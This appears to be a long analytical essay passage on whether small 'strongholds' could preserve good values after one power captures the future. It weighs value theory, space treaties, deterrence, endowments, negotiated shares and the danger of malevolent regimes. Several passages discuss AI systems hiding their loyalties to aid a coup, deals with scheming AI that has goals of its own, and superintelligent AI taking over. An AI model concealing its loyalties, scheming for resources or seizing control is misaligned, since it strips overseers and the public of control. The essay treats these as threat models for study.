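Someone unsure which view is right might average them, assuming that a full future matters equally on both. If they split their confidence evenly between proportional value and the curve from the example, the programme would gain about 0.026, equivalent to cutting the chance of capture by 2.6 percentage points. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this way of comparing the views. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. If both views must always agree on the value of the best future, that discovery should have made anyone unsure between them give the proportional view,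 which sets no upper limit on value, less than a billionth of its earlier weight, which seems absurd.

On the methods that MacAskill and Moorhouse find more plausible, more is at stake if value has no limit. If a full future matters 1,000 times as much on the proportional view, the same averaging makes the programme worth only about a tenth of a point, about what it would be worth if the other view were ignored. They do not want to draw strong conclusions from such comparisons, and they also note that giving a small fraction of all resources to easily satisfied views could achieve nearly everything that matters on those views. That seems a good reason to want at least one small stronghold, but it is a poor reason to spend heavily on making it larger, because its size matters little on the views that most favour having one.

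### Ordinary uses and the best ones

The argument so far assumes that 1% of resources in good hands is worth 1% as much as all resources in good hands. But perhaps one use of resources is far better than almost any other. If pleasure is all that matters, the best use might be whatever physical process produces the most pleasure per joule of energy. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "valorium" to mean whatever good gives the most value per unit of resources. Its precise version of the hypothesis is that, among the less efficient uses people are likely to choose, those with positive value yield on average less than a thousandth as much value as the best use.

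If value is proportional to resources and this hypothesis is true, who runs the stronghold matters enormously. If a free future in which everyone is decent but nobody makes valorium is worth 0.001, a stronghold that devoted its 1% to valorium would be worth 0.01, ten times as much. The programme would still gain 0.001, whereas removing the 20% chance of capture would gain only 0.0002. A stronghold run by people with ordinary good values would be worth 0.00001, so hardly anyone should work on it.

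This argument for strongholds is fragile, though. A free future would probably include some people who wanted to make valorium. If they held 5% of the resources, removing the chance of capture would gain about 0.01, ten times as much as the programme would. The founders would also have to know what valorium is, which nobody does.

There is some evidence that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness he felt before his epileptic seizures. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Other evidence suggests the difference is smaller. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasant feelings do too. In straw polls,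 MacAskill and Assadi also found that people were generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though a wish not to die could explain that. MacAskill and Assadi recommend agnosticism, since all this evidence comes from human brains, which did not evolve for happiness, and so doesn't settle much.

*Better Futures* expresses more confidence that the best uses stand out, but by a much smaller margin, since its test is whether most uses achieve less than half the value of the best. A stronghold could still be worthwhile if the gap were about twofold, whereas a thousandfold gap would make ordinary good values nearly worthless.

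### What happens in the other 99%

In the worked example, the ruler's territory has no value. If the ruler is instead malevolent and value is proportional to resources, the total is terrible even with a stronghold, but the stronghold's contribution doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 because it also keeps 1% of the resources from being used for harm.

If value levels off, the result depends on how one combines good and harm. One method applies the curve to the total good and the total harm separately, then subtracts the harm from the good. The other subtracts first, then applies the curve to the difference. This comparison assumes that the curve has the same shape for harm as for good, and that without a stronghold the ruler would use everything for harm.

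| How value works | Gain from the stronghold if the rest is empty | Gain if the rest is as bad as it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Levels off, good and bad counted separately | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Levels off, bad subtracted from good first | 0.505 | 0.0002 |

With separate counting, the stronghold's happy people matter as much as they would in an otherwise empty universe, but with subtraction first they barely matter, because they offset only a small part of an enormous quantity of suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse think separate counting is more natural, though it also means that even a tiny amount of suffering can spoil a future. On that method, if there is no limit to how bad things can get, the stronghold's main benefit under a malevolent ruler may be that it keeps territory out of the ruler's hands.

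A stronghold could also give an indifferent ruler a reason to do harm. If nobody else cared about suffering, such a ruler would have no reason to create it. But the ruler can threaten a community that does care, demanding its resources, and may sometimes carry out the threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that even a small risk of this could remove much of the value of a world divided between groups with different values. If value is proportional to resources and harm weighs as much as good, a ruler who uses 1% of all resources to carry out threats would cancel the value of a stronghold that holds 1%. If harm weighs a hundred times as much, 0.01% would be enough. They say they have not looked into threats deeply, and little has been published on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

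### Whether good values would win anyway

A stronghold would be unnecessary if nearly everyone, including the ruler, eventually came to want what is good. Bostrom suggested something like this in defence of Dichotomy when he wrote that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough while others escape. On this view, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%.

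A captured world with a 1% stronghold seems to meet that condition, but for the wrong reason. Such a world falls short because someone else owns 99% of it, and moral progress inside the stronghold cannot change that. The ruler would have to improve morally too. According to *Better Futures*, a surprising number of readers of its drafts believed that a global dictator would improve in this way under the right conditions.

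MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this, both about dictators and about people generally. People with very different outlooks now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement would probably weaken once technology let each group pursue exactly what it valued most. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who start together are still close after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles. Past moral progress is limited evidence too, because much of it happened when mistreated groups campaigned for themselves, which animals such as chickens cannot do.

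More philosophical arguments support the same conclusion. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are none, it is hard to see why people with different starting points would reach the same detailed view. Very capable AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but a ruler might only ask them how to get more of what he already wanted.

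The behaviour of billionaires is a small test of the hope that great wealth leads people to spend mostly on moral ends. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Giving may be a larger share of their spending, perhaps 20–50%, because they reinvest most of their income. Even so, their giving does not suggest that a ruler with a galaxy's resources would spend mostly on moral ends.

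The best case for strongholds is a partial convergence, in which decent communities improve over time but rulers don't. The founders would then need only roughly good values, whereas without any convergence they would have to get a great deal right from the start. *Better Futures* gives a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is about 0.03. An average stronghold would then achieve about 3% of the value its territory allowed. If value were proportional to territory, a stronghold with 1% of the total would achieve about 0.0003 of the value of the best possible future.

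### What survives of Maxipok

A defender of Maxipok can give up Dichotomy and claim only that most lock-ins that push civilisation off the best course destroy over 90% of its value. These lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so trying to prevent existential catastrophes would still be a good guide to most decisions. The weaker claim allows for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between good and bad groups.

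If value is proportional to resources, a 1% stronghold raises the value of a captured future only from 0 to 0.01. That future is still nearly worthless, so it isn't an exception to Dichotomy. The argument from divided resources is a much stronger objection to Dichotomy when the shares are large. If the programme in the example could keep 30% instead of 1%, it would gain 0.03, as much as cutting the chance of capture by three percentage points. Someone who holds the proportional view should therefore support a small stronghold only if it takes little effort compared with prevention, or if it is a realistic first step towards a much larger share.

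If thousands of independent groups divided the universe, their successes and failures would mostly average out, and the total would be hard to predict or change. The best plan might then be to ensure civilisation survives until the division, much as Maxipok recommends. This reasoning does not apply after capture, because one ruler decides what happens to 99% of the resources.

A more radical defence is that only extinction has permanent effects, and that dictatorships and changes of values eventually fade. If so, strongholds would be pointless, but so would most efforts to prevent capture. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a lasting lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. That is only a judgement, but anyone who fears permanent capture already accepts that extinction is not the only thing that can have permanent effects.

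Maxipok was also only meant as a rule of thumb, which can have exceptions and still be useful. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stricter version, on which any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Refuting that version does not show that people would do better by following some other rule. Maxipok is simple and requires little agreement about what a good future looks like. Rival governments might all agree not to destroy the world, even if that meant accepting a strong world government, but they would find it much harder to agree on whose values a protected 1% should preserve.

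## How a stronghold could be created

A stronghold could come about in at least five ways. Governments could each keep enough power to protect their own values, so they would not need to agree on whose values to protect. A community could also settle distant territory or get a treaty to reserve some for it, make itself too difficult to be worth conquering, build up an institution with money and a fixed purpose, or bargain for a share. Hardly anyone has proposed these measures with strongholds in mind. Most of their advocates want to prevent a global takeover or divide the future fairly, so it takes some inference to say how the same measures would serve a small community facing a much stronger power.

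### Keeping several powers independent

The political route is to prevent any country or company from ever having sole control of a decisive technology. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the last essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* series, explains how sole control could turn into world government almost by accident. Suppose one project builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The project has to decide whose orders the AI will follow, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If AI labour soon makes up more than 99% of the economy, the board then decides what happens to everyone else, including whether to hand power back.

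Within a country, a small group could use AI to stage a coup. The AI systems might be loyal to one leader, hide their true loyalties, or give the group skills in strategy, hacking or weapons design that nobody else has. Governments could guard against this by buying military AI from several suppliers, having more than one branch of government oversee it, and requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. AI companies would also need security that restricts even senior executives.

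MacAskill wants to stop any one country, even a democracy, from becoming dominant, because a government that no longer needs its people as workers or soldiers could easily stop being democratic. Several countries could build advanced AI together, or the leading country's allies could keep control of something it needs. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already have essential or nearly essential parts of the chip industry. Chip factories take so long to build that these countries would have bargaining power early in a period of rapid AI progress. They would lose it once the leader had its own factories, so they would have to use it before then, perhaps to secure guarantees of their independence.

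If this route worked perfectly, there would be no global agent and no need for a stronghold. It produces a stronghold when it partly fails, so that one power takes most of the world but a few countries have enough chips, weapons and AI to stay out. The values of those countries' governments then survive, and they may not be much better than the global power's. The proposals' wider purpose is what MacAskill calls "viatopia", a state of the world in which many moral views can flourish and society can still steer towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

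MacAskill warns that some of these measures could feed an arms race. In 2025 he also thought a joint AI project with China was extremely infeasible politically, though he pointed out that Britain and France became allies after centuries of war. By late 2026, at least one important technology, space launch, was becoming more concentrated. In November, in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the US could then lock its rivals out of space.

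### Settling or reserving distant territory

Launch capacity matters because space is the only place where a community could escape a power that ruled the whole Earth. The community could go early and hold the territory it finds, or persuade governments to set some aside by treaty. These plans conflict because the first depends on people being allowed to claim land, which the treaty would have to prevent.

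The Space Settlement Institute advocates settling space early. Its *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City on the Moon?* calls for legal recognition of private settlements' land claims on the Moon and Mars, so that settlement can pay for itself and humanity no longer depends on one planet. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) argues instead for keeping space as a commons under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which it says corporate lobbying is eroding. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk*, neither the treaty nor the later UN guidelines provide internationally recognised development rights or any structure for enforcing them. A settlement's title to its land would therefore depend on whoever could enforce it, and after a global takeover that would be the global agent.

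A rush to settle space might also create the danger that a stronghold is meant to guard against. The Sun gives out roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a company that captured 1% of it would have about ten million times as much as the whole planet receives. MacAskill thinks this could let one country or company outgrow all the others without fighting them. He expects the default rule in space to be "seizers keepers", under which whoever takes resources first keeps them indefinitely, and there is no reason to think the first to arrive would have the best values. In a talk listed in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone can compete with "Locusts" that use all their resources to replicate as fast as possible. A settlement that spent part of its income on living well would be at a disadvantage against them.

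Reserving territory avoids the race if enough governments agree. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests dividing the solar system's resources evenly among everyone alive today, with some held back for future generations. If 83 million people, about 1% of the world's population, shared the same good values and pooled their claims, they would have a stronghold with about 1% of whatever was handed out, without having to convert or fight anyone. They would still have to keep it, and the solar system is a tiny part of what lies within reach, but they could use their share as a base for expansion.

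For everything farther away, the proposals on the same list include intense review of every payload bound beyond Earth orbit and a moratorium on interstellar travel until people know how to govern across such distances, or until a fixed date such as 2100. MacAskill would add small clauses to new laws and treaties. One might make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and another might limit the use of space resources once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. For Mars, Haqq-Misra (2026), in *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, looks for lessons in the international unions that states already use to coordinate telecommunications and post.

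If a global agent took over in 2080 under a moratorium on leaving the solar system, nobody would have left, and the payload inspectors would already have the means to keep everyone in. But a small community with few rockets would probably lose an open race anyway, so it gives up little by accepting a ban that also binds the strongest competitors.

The rules would have to exist before large-scale settlement looks imminent, because MacAskill expects perhaps only a few years between governments realising it is coming and its start. In 2026 settlement still seemed distant, unless AI speeds things up a great deal. Planetary Radio (2026) reported that most observers expected China's first crewed Moon landing around 2030. The Belfer Center's *The New Space Race* describes a contest among the US, China, emerging space powers and private companies, so no competitor has yet shut the others out. Forethought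 was running a six-month fellowship on space governance with three full-time scholars and wanted someone to found a think tank on the subject. It was less confident in this project than in the others on its list, since space may matter only late in a period of rapid AI progress.

### Making conquest cost more than it gains

A community that cannot get out of reach might still make itself not worth taking. Let V be what the ruler would gain by conquering it, C the cost of the conquest, D the damage the community could do in return, and q the chance that it would manage to do it. A ruler who simply weighs gains against losses will leave the community alone if

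V < C + qD.

A small stronghold has one advantage here because the ruler would gain little by taking it. If the ruler has 99 units of resources and the stronghold has 1, then V is 1. Even if the conquest itself used up no resources, a 50% chance of destroying slightly more than 2 of the ruler's 99 units would be enough to deter the ruler.

V also includes the value to the ruler of removing the danger. A community that can destroy 2 units today might be able to destroy 20 in a century, so every weapon it builds gives the ruler a reason to attack before the next one is ready. The community therefore has to have a deterrent before the ruler can strike safely, and maintain it for as long as the ruler lasts. The deterrent may fail altogether against a malevolent agent that would accept heavy losses for the chance to hurt the people inside.

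MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with the correct moral views would be more likely to win by force. They could deter an attack without being able to win, but only if they were ready to cause enormous harm after they had already lost. Decent people may refuse to do that, and their threat would not deter a ruler who knew they would refuse.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a way round this problem for great powers that want to hold each other to a deal. Each could give control of its response to AI systems built to retaliate even when retaliation no longer serves any purpose. The Cold War's "Dead Hand" mechanism for nuclear retaliation was a crude version, but AI could answer a small breach with a small punishment. Each power would find it hard, however, to prove to the other that its system works as described.

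The same essay explains how rivals could keep a balance as they grow. Each expands in proportion to the other and retaliates if the other expands too fast. This can work if each can see what the other is doing, if no single breach would be decisive, and if both care enough about future cooperation. The SALT and START treaties limited nuclear arsenals on roughly this basis, with satellites and inspections to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences so that both sides would stay vulnerable. Against a ruler with 99% of everything, a single breach would usually be decisive, so the method suits powers that are still close to equal. A small community would benefit mainly by living under the protection of one of these powers.

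The discussion in *ForeWord* gives some idea of how deterrence stood in late 2026. Parrack and Davidson considered how rivals might resist American control of space by jamming, hacking, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites, all of which a weaker power could do to a stronger one. They also asked whether space dominance could break nuclear deterrence, using interceptors like those planned for Golden Dome, the American missile-defence project. Parrack expects the US to build that capability but refrain from using it. Nobody seems to have proposed deterrence as a way to protect a community's values, so applying it here is an inference from arms control.

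### Founding an institution that lasts

An institution with a fixed purpose, its own income and rules for choosing successors can start small and start now. It guards against slow dangers such as poverty, the death of its founders and their heirs losing interest. It has no defence against confiscation, so it would survive a takeover only if the global agent respected property or if the institution had already spent its money on territory or defences.

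A stronghold might grow large by saving patiently. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, notes that people who care about the future as much as the present tend to save more, and so eventually own a larger share of the world's wealth. But an endowment that began with a millionth of all wealth and grew two per cent a year faster than everything else would need about 465 years to reach 1%. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the major decisions may come too soon for this. They also point out that very patient people can be selfish or follow a mistaken ideology.

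Buying claims to space might be quicker. If governments auctioned star systems, twice as much money would buy roughly twice as many stars. The idea sounds silly, but people also treated the first serious proposal to auction radio frequencies as a joke, and the first such auction in the US raised more than $600 million.

Governments might instead give every citizen a tradable claim to some stars. These claims could be worth far more than all existing wealth, so an institution's savings would buy few of them at a fair price. It could buy more if people sold their claims for much less than they were worth, as happened with vouchers in Russia in the 1990s. The Russian government gave all citizens vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people, struggling through hyperinflation, sold theirs almost immediately for very little. A small number of insiders ended up with most of the wealth.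 A benevolent institution could buy up claims in the same way, but it would then have gained its territory because the sellers didn't know what their claims were worth.

Asking supporters to pledge their future claims would be fairer, but according to Forethought's essay on early agreements, courts probably wouldn't enforce such pledges. The essay also suggests that society might cap each person's pledges at around 10% of their eventual claim, to limit the damage from rash decisions.

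Pledges would also help with people who may want a stronghold to exist but prefer others to pay for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls something that many people want to exist for moral reasons a "moral public good". Suppose a thousand people each value a unit of money spent on a stronghold one hundredth as much as a unit spent on themselves. Nobody will give alone, because giving one unit costs them 1 and gets them something they value at only 0.01. If they all give one unit, each still loses 1 but gets something they value at 10. An institution could arrange this by collecting pledges that take effect only once enough people have signed.

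People have long objected to fixing an institution's purpose permanently. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because "The earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill likewise wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless people renew them. He cites Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which helped to persuade countries other than the US to join, and permanent agreements replaced them nine years later. Renewing their own charter would let a stronghold's members correct their founders' mistakes, but if renewal required the ruler's approval, the charter would protect them only until the next renewal date.

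Nobody appears to have founded an institution to outlast a global agent, so this route is also an inference. The nearest proposal, on Forethought's list of projects, is for an independent body that would never lie to AI systems, would hold money for them in escrow, and would reward those that could have tried to take over but didn't. A body with a long record of keeping its word would also help anyone hoping to negotiate.

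### Agreeing on a share before anyone has won

Two rivals who are both afraid of losing can do better by agreeing in advance to share. MacAskill argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. In an example from Forethought's essay on early agreements, the US and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each side's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same, the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units (√(10,000 × 1)). An equal split would guarantee each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

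The likely winner would concede less as its lead grows. If its chance of winning is p, it would concede at most 1 − 10,000^(p − 1) of the total if it has logarithmic utility, but only about 1 − p if it values resources in proportion to their amount.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Most it would concede, logarithmic utility | Most it would concede, proportional utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 50% |
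| 90% | 60% | 10% |
| 99% | 9% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Even a rival that was almost sure to win would therefore have reason to concede a 1% stronghold until very late. But the calculation assumes that both sides agree on the odds, and leaders who overrate their chances will concede less.

It also assumes that the weaker side is a great power. Neither government in the example has to be benevolent, and a community with better values would gain only if it lived inside one of them or if both agreed to set something aside for it. Forethought still welcomes such deals because two systems allow comparison, competition and trade, whereas a single autocrat could leave people with nowhere else to go. As of November 2026, Parrack and Davidson had discussed a grand bargain between the US and China, but neither government had signed one.

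A promise made before victory may not bind afterwards. Once one side is confident that it could take almost everything, it has a strong reason to break the deal, and neither sanctions nor a bad reputation would matter much to a power that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Forethought's essay looks at several remedies:

- **Short agreements.** The parties could cover only the next 20 years or so and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly provided for a review after 30 years. But whoever was stronger by then would dictate the new terms, and both sides might race for position as the date approached.
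- **Self-punishment.** Each side could install AI systems able to damage its own side if it broke the deal, and let the other inspect them.
- **Merging.** The powers could combine some of their functions, as European countries combined trade policy and in many cases currencies, until they depended on each other too much to fight.
- **A joint enforcer.** They could build an AI-controlled military force strong enough to deter either of them from breaking the deal.

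A joint enforcer strong enough to control the winner would itself be very close to a global agent. Forethought hopes that both sides could design the enforcer's AI together, check its motives and make it tamper-proof, which nobody could do with human generals. If that hope proved wrong, the enforcer itself would be the threat. The essay is unsure whether such a deal is possible, but more hopeful than not.

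A party that doubts a promise will also want to be promised more. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses offers that people might make to AI systems with goals of their own. An AI that was unsure whether people would keep their word would want more generous terms. A powerful one that cared about the amount of resources it got might ignore anything less than a substantial fraction of control over the future. If a party thinks a promise has a one in four chance of being kept, and values resources in proportion to their amount, it will want an offer four times as large as one it was sure of.

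### What a victor might concede

A community with no earlier agreement would have to ask the victor for a share. In the US–China example, suppose the winner has logarithmic utility and grows from 10 units to 10,000. If it then gave away 1% of its units, it would lose only about one seven-hundredth of the utility it had gained from that growth. A winner might accept so small a loss to avoid the trouble of a conquest, to keep an old promise, or because it cares slightly about the people who would benefit.

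But the hostile power needs some reason of that kind to spare a stronghold. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight by leaving a gap for the Earth. This is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it but won't send the money, because being rich gives him no reason to pay for something he doesn't want. Asking for a 1% stronghold would be like asking him for $1.7 billion.

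The community could offer to work for its share, but economics does not guarantee that the offer would be attractive. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. By specialising and trading, they cut this to 25 and 45. But the law only compares trading with not trading, and assumes that Sylvania survives either way. A conqueror could instead take Sylvania's land and use it more productively. The community's work might also be worth less than its upkeep, as was true of some cart horses after cars arrived.

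*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, suggests that less goodwill might be enough. It argues that AI trained on human writing might care about humanity roughly as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they probably wouldn't want to exterminate if sparing it were safe and took few resources. People could then live very well on a tiny part of the universe, though they could never get more. One commenter called this a fragile equilibrium, since slightly less goodwill would lead to extinction and slightly more to real power-sharing. Another pointed out that the AI's industry would get in humanity's way at some stage, so the AI would have to choose to give something up.

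Yudkowsky's argument and this one are compatible. He denies that an agent with no concern for people would spare them just because space is large, while the essay is about what would follow if the agent had a little concern. The important disagreement is over whether the victor would have any such concern. MacAskill treats this as something people can influence. He suggests that AI with some concern for humanity might take over without violence and leave people a flourishing, sovereign society on Earth while it controlled everything outside the solar system. He sees that possibility as one reason to give AI good values as well as trying to control it.

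Any share conceded this way would probably be closer to one planet than to 1% of the cosmos. A share that small would be worth much only if value levels off early as resources increase.

A community that already owns something has better prospects, because it can exchange what it values less for what it values more. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a majority that wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a utilitarian minority that takes all the other accessible galaxies, so both get nearly everything they want. Groups can also gain from trade if they differ in patience, attitude to risk, or the kinds of star system they prefer. They can gain much less when both want every resource for rival purposes, like worshippers of different gods who refuse to share a temple.

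People may also accept less in early trades. Those who are still poor by future standards might give up distant galaxies for comfort now, but once they are rich they may want the galaxies too. Under a single ruler, there is only one possible buyer, so any trade depends on what that ruler wants.

### How threats can destroy the gains

A ruler might use threats instead of bargaining. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources. Whatever Bob decides, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

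Harm may take far fewer resources to produce than good, so a ruler could use few resources to make a stronghold lose everything by threatening to cause harm. If the community refuses the ruler's demands and the ruler carries out the threat, the harm could cancel all the good that the stronghold does. If the community gives in, it could lose nearly all its territory to prevent that harm. A firm policy of never giving in would remove the ruler's reason to make threats, but only if the ruler believed it, and a ruler who wasn't sure might test it.

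MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the correct moral views may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. They are also unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would be stable. They conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats even if this requires sacrifices. That counts against the deterrent route, because a machine built to retaliate is a standing threat, and anyone who learned how to build one could use it for extortion.

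### The routes compared

Nobody has worked out what these routes would cost, so the table gives only rough comparisons.

| Route | Cost | When it must be in place | Global agents it could work against | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political: several independent powers | Moderate in money, high in diplomacy | Before anyone has a decisive lead | Any kind, if its control is still incomplete | MacAskill, to prevent capture; its use for strongholds is an inference |
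| Physical: early settlement | Very high | Before one power controls who can leave | Any kind that cannot reach the settlement | Space Settlement Institute, for other reasons; its use against a global agent is an inference |
| Physical: shares reserved by treaty | Low at first | Before large-scale settlement looks imminent | One that keeps treaties, or cannot yet break them safely | Forethought, to share resources widely; its use for strongholds is an inference |
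| Deterrent | High, and permanent | Before the ruler can strike safely | Indifferent or mistaken, if it weighs costs | Inference from arms control |
| Institutional | Low at first | As early as possible, since growth is slow | Indifferent or mistaken, if it respects property | Inference from work on patient saving |
| Negotiated before victory | Low in money, high in diplomacy | While the winner is still uncertain | Any kind that fears losing, if someone can enforce the deal | Forethought, for great powers; its use for small communities is an inference |
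| Negotiated after victory | Whatever the victor asks | After capture, though any goodwill must already exist | One with slight goodwill, or one that wants something the community has | MacAskill and Moorhouse, for trade between groups that each hold some power; its use under a single ruler is an inference |

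## The view that malevolent strongholds must be prevented

Some people who worry mainly about extreme suffering think preventing malevolent strongholds is more urgent than founding benevolent ones, because almost every way of creating a stronghold would also work for people who wanted to torture others undisturbed.

David Althaus, who writes about the long-term dangers of malevolent leaders, briefly argued for this worry in reply to an estimate of how likely a permanent world dictatorship is. He thought the estimate left out a more likely danger, that a terrible regime would keep control of only part of the future.

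### Losing everything or losing a part

Stephen Clare's *Stable totalitarianism* (2024), an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, originally put the chance that a totalitarian regime would control the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Clare multiplied three guesses: a 10% chance that someone would invent an AI system that gave its owner a decisive edge over all rivals, a 3% chance that the first state to have it would be or become totalitarian, and a 1% chance that this state could use it to entrench its rule forever. An 80,000 Hours newsletter introducing the article, *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), put the chance at "much less than 1%".

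Althaus replied that such a regime, or one that follows a fanatical ideology, is considerably more likely to control a non-trivial fraction of the universe and cause astronomical suffering there indefinitely. He put the chance at perhaps more than 1%, though he admitted he had not thought much about the subject. Both estimates could be right, because Clare's concerned the whole world and Althaus's only a part of it.

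Clare has since revised the calculation in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible within roughly a century, a 25% chance that someone tries to use it that way, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The product is about 0.3%, a hundred times the original figure. An estimate that changes this much when revised doesn't deserve much weight.

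The revised article also describes a scenario in which only one large country is lost. Its government could buy, copy or steal the necessary technology after others had invented it. 80,000 Hours suggests that control of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. But the 5% in the calculation doesn't fit this scenario, since a regime that only wants to keep its own country needs no decisive advantage over anyone else. The first two guesses multiply to 6.25%. If they are right, Althaus's 1% requires only a 16% chance that a regime which tries to entrench itself at home succeeds.

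That seems quite possible, but a regime secure at home would gain a share of the universe only if it also reached space before others had claimed everything worth having.

### Extrapolating from today's autocracies

Althaus supported his estimate with what he called a naive extrapolation. He thought autocratic regimes might account for 20–25% of world output. If they kept that share and never reformed, they would control 20–25% of humanity's future.

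Most of that share belongs to China. At the 2026 level of world output, 20–25% is about $25–31 trillion, and China's economy is around $20 trillion. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a much longer essay on the same worry, describes China's government as authoritarian but pragmatic, and Althaus thinks most people in China are probably doing fairly well. The essay finds only three authoritarian states clearly governed by a fanatical ideology: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its output.

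Shares of output also change. If a bloc with 25% of the world economy grew at 2% a year while the rest grew at 3%, its share would fall to about 11% within a century. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives several reasons to expect fanatical societies to fall behind. They reject evidence, drive away talented people and make enemies of potential allies. But they can also steal technology, leave their weapons scientists free to think clearly, and devote more of their resources to military power. Full democracies spend about 40% less on their armed forces than authoritarian regimes. If AI settles how the future is divided within a few decades, fanatical societies may decline too slowly to affect the outcome.

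A bloc with a quarter of world output might also not get a quarter of the future. If one power eventually takes everything, the bloc gets either all of it or nothing. It keeps a partial share only if the future stays divided. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that several powers, rather than one, would have transformative AI. If a world that starts out divided stays that way, Althaus's 1% would require about a 1.4% chance that fanatics permanently hold some part of it.

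So the extrapolation is poor evidence for 20–25%, but the conclusion holds even for a much smaller share. Half a per cent of the accessible star systems is still about 5 × 10¹⁹ systems. The more serious doubt is whether today's fanatical regimes will get any share at all, since *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers it almost impossible for them to catch up in AI. But new fanatical regimes may arise. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust, and a fanatical group could seize a country that already had advanced AI.

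A malevolent movement might gain a stronghold without seizing anything. The essay estimates very roughly that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12% of the world's population, hold fanatical views, based mainly on whether they support ideological violence. The total depends heavily on where one draws the line. If governments divided the solar system evenly among everyone alive, as Forethought has suggested, these people would receive 6–12% of it. They belong to movements that mostly hate each other, so they would be very unlikely to pool their shares, but a single large movement could pool its members' shares as easily as a benevolent community could.

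### Why cruelty may matter more than indifference

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Fanatics are not necessarily sadists. Many have sincere moral convictions and would die for their cause, whereas sadists and psychopaths are usually self-interested. But fanatics and sadists are both dangerous because they may want other people to suffer for its own sake, sadists because they enjoy it and many fanatics because they think their enemies deserve it.

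An indifferent ruler causes suffering only as a by-product, and by-products become easier to avoid as technology improves. Far fewer people die of infectious disease and starvation than in 1800, largely because people have learned how to prevent those deaths. The essay argues that powerful people's values will matter more as accidents and natural harms decline. Factory owners who cause suffering by accident might find a better process, but better technology will help owners who want to cause suffering to cause more of it.

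Althaus adds that altruists could bargain with an indifferent ruler. Suppose the cheapest way to train AI systems made them suffer. A ruler who cared only about output might switch to a slightly more expensive method in exchange for some resources. A ruler who wanted them to suffer would demand far more, and a fanatic might refuse any deal as a betrayal of sacred principles.

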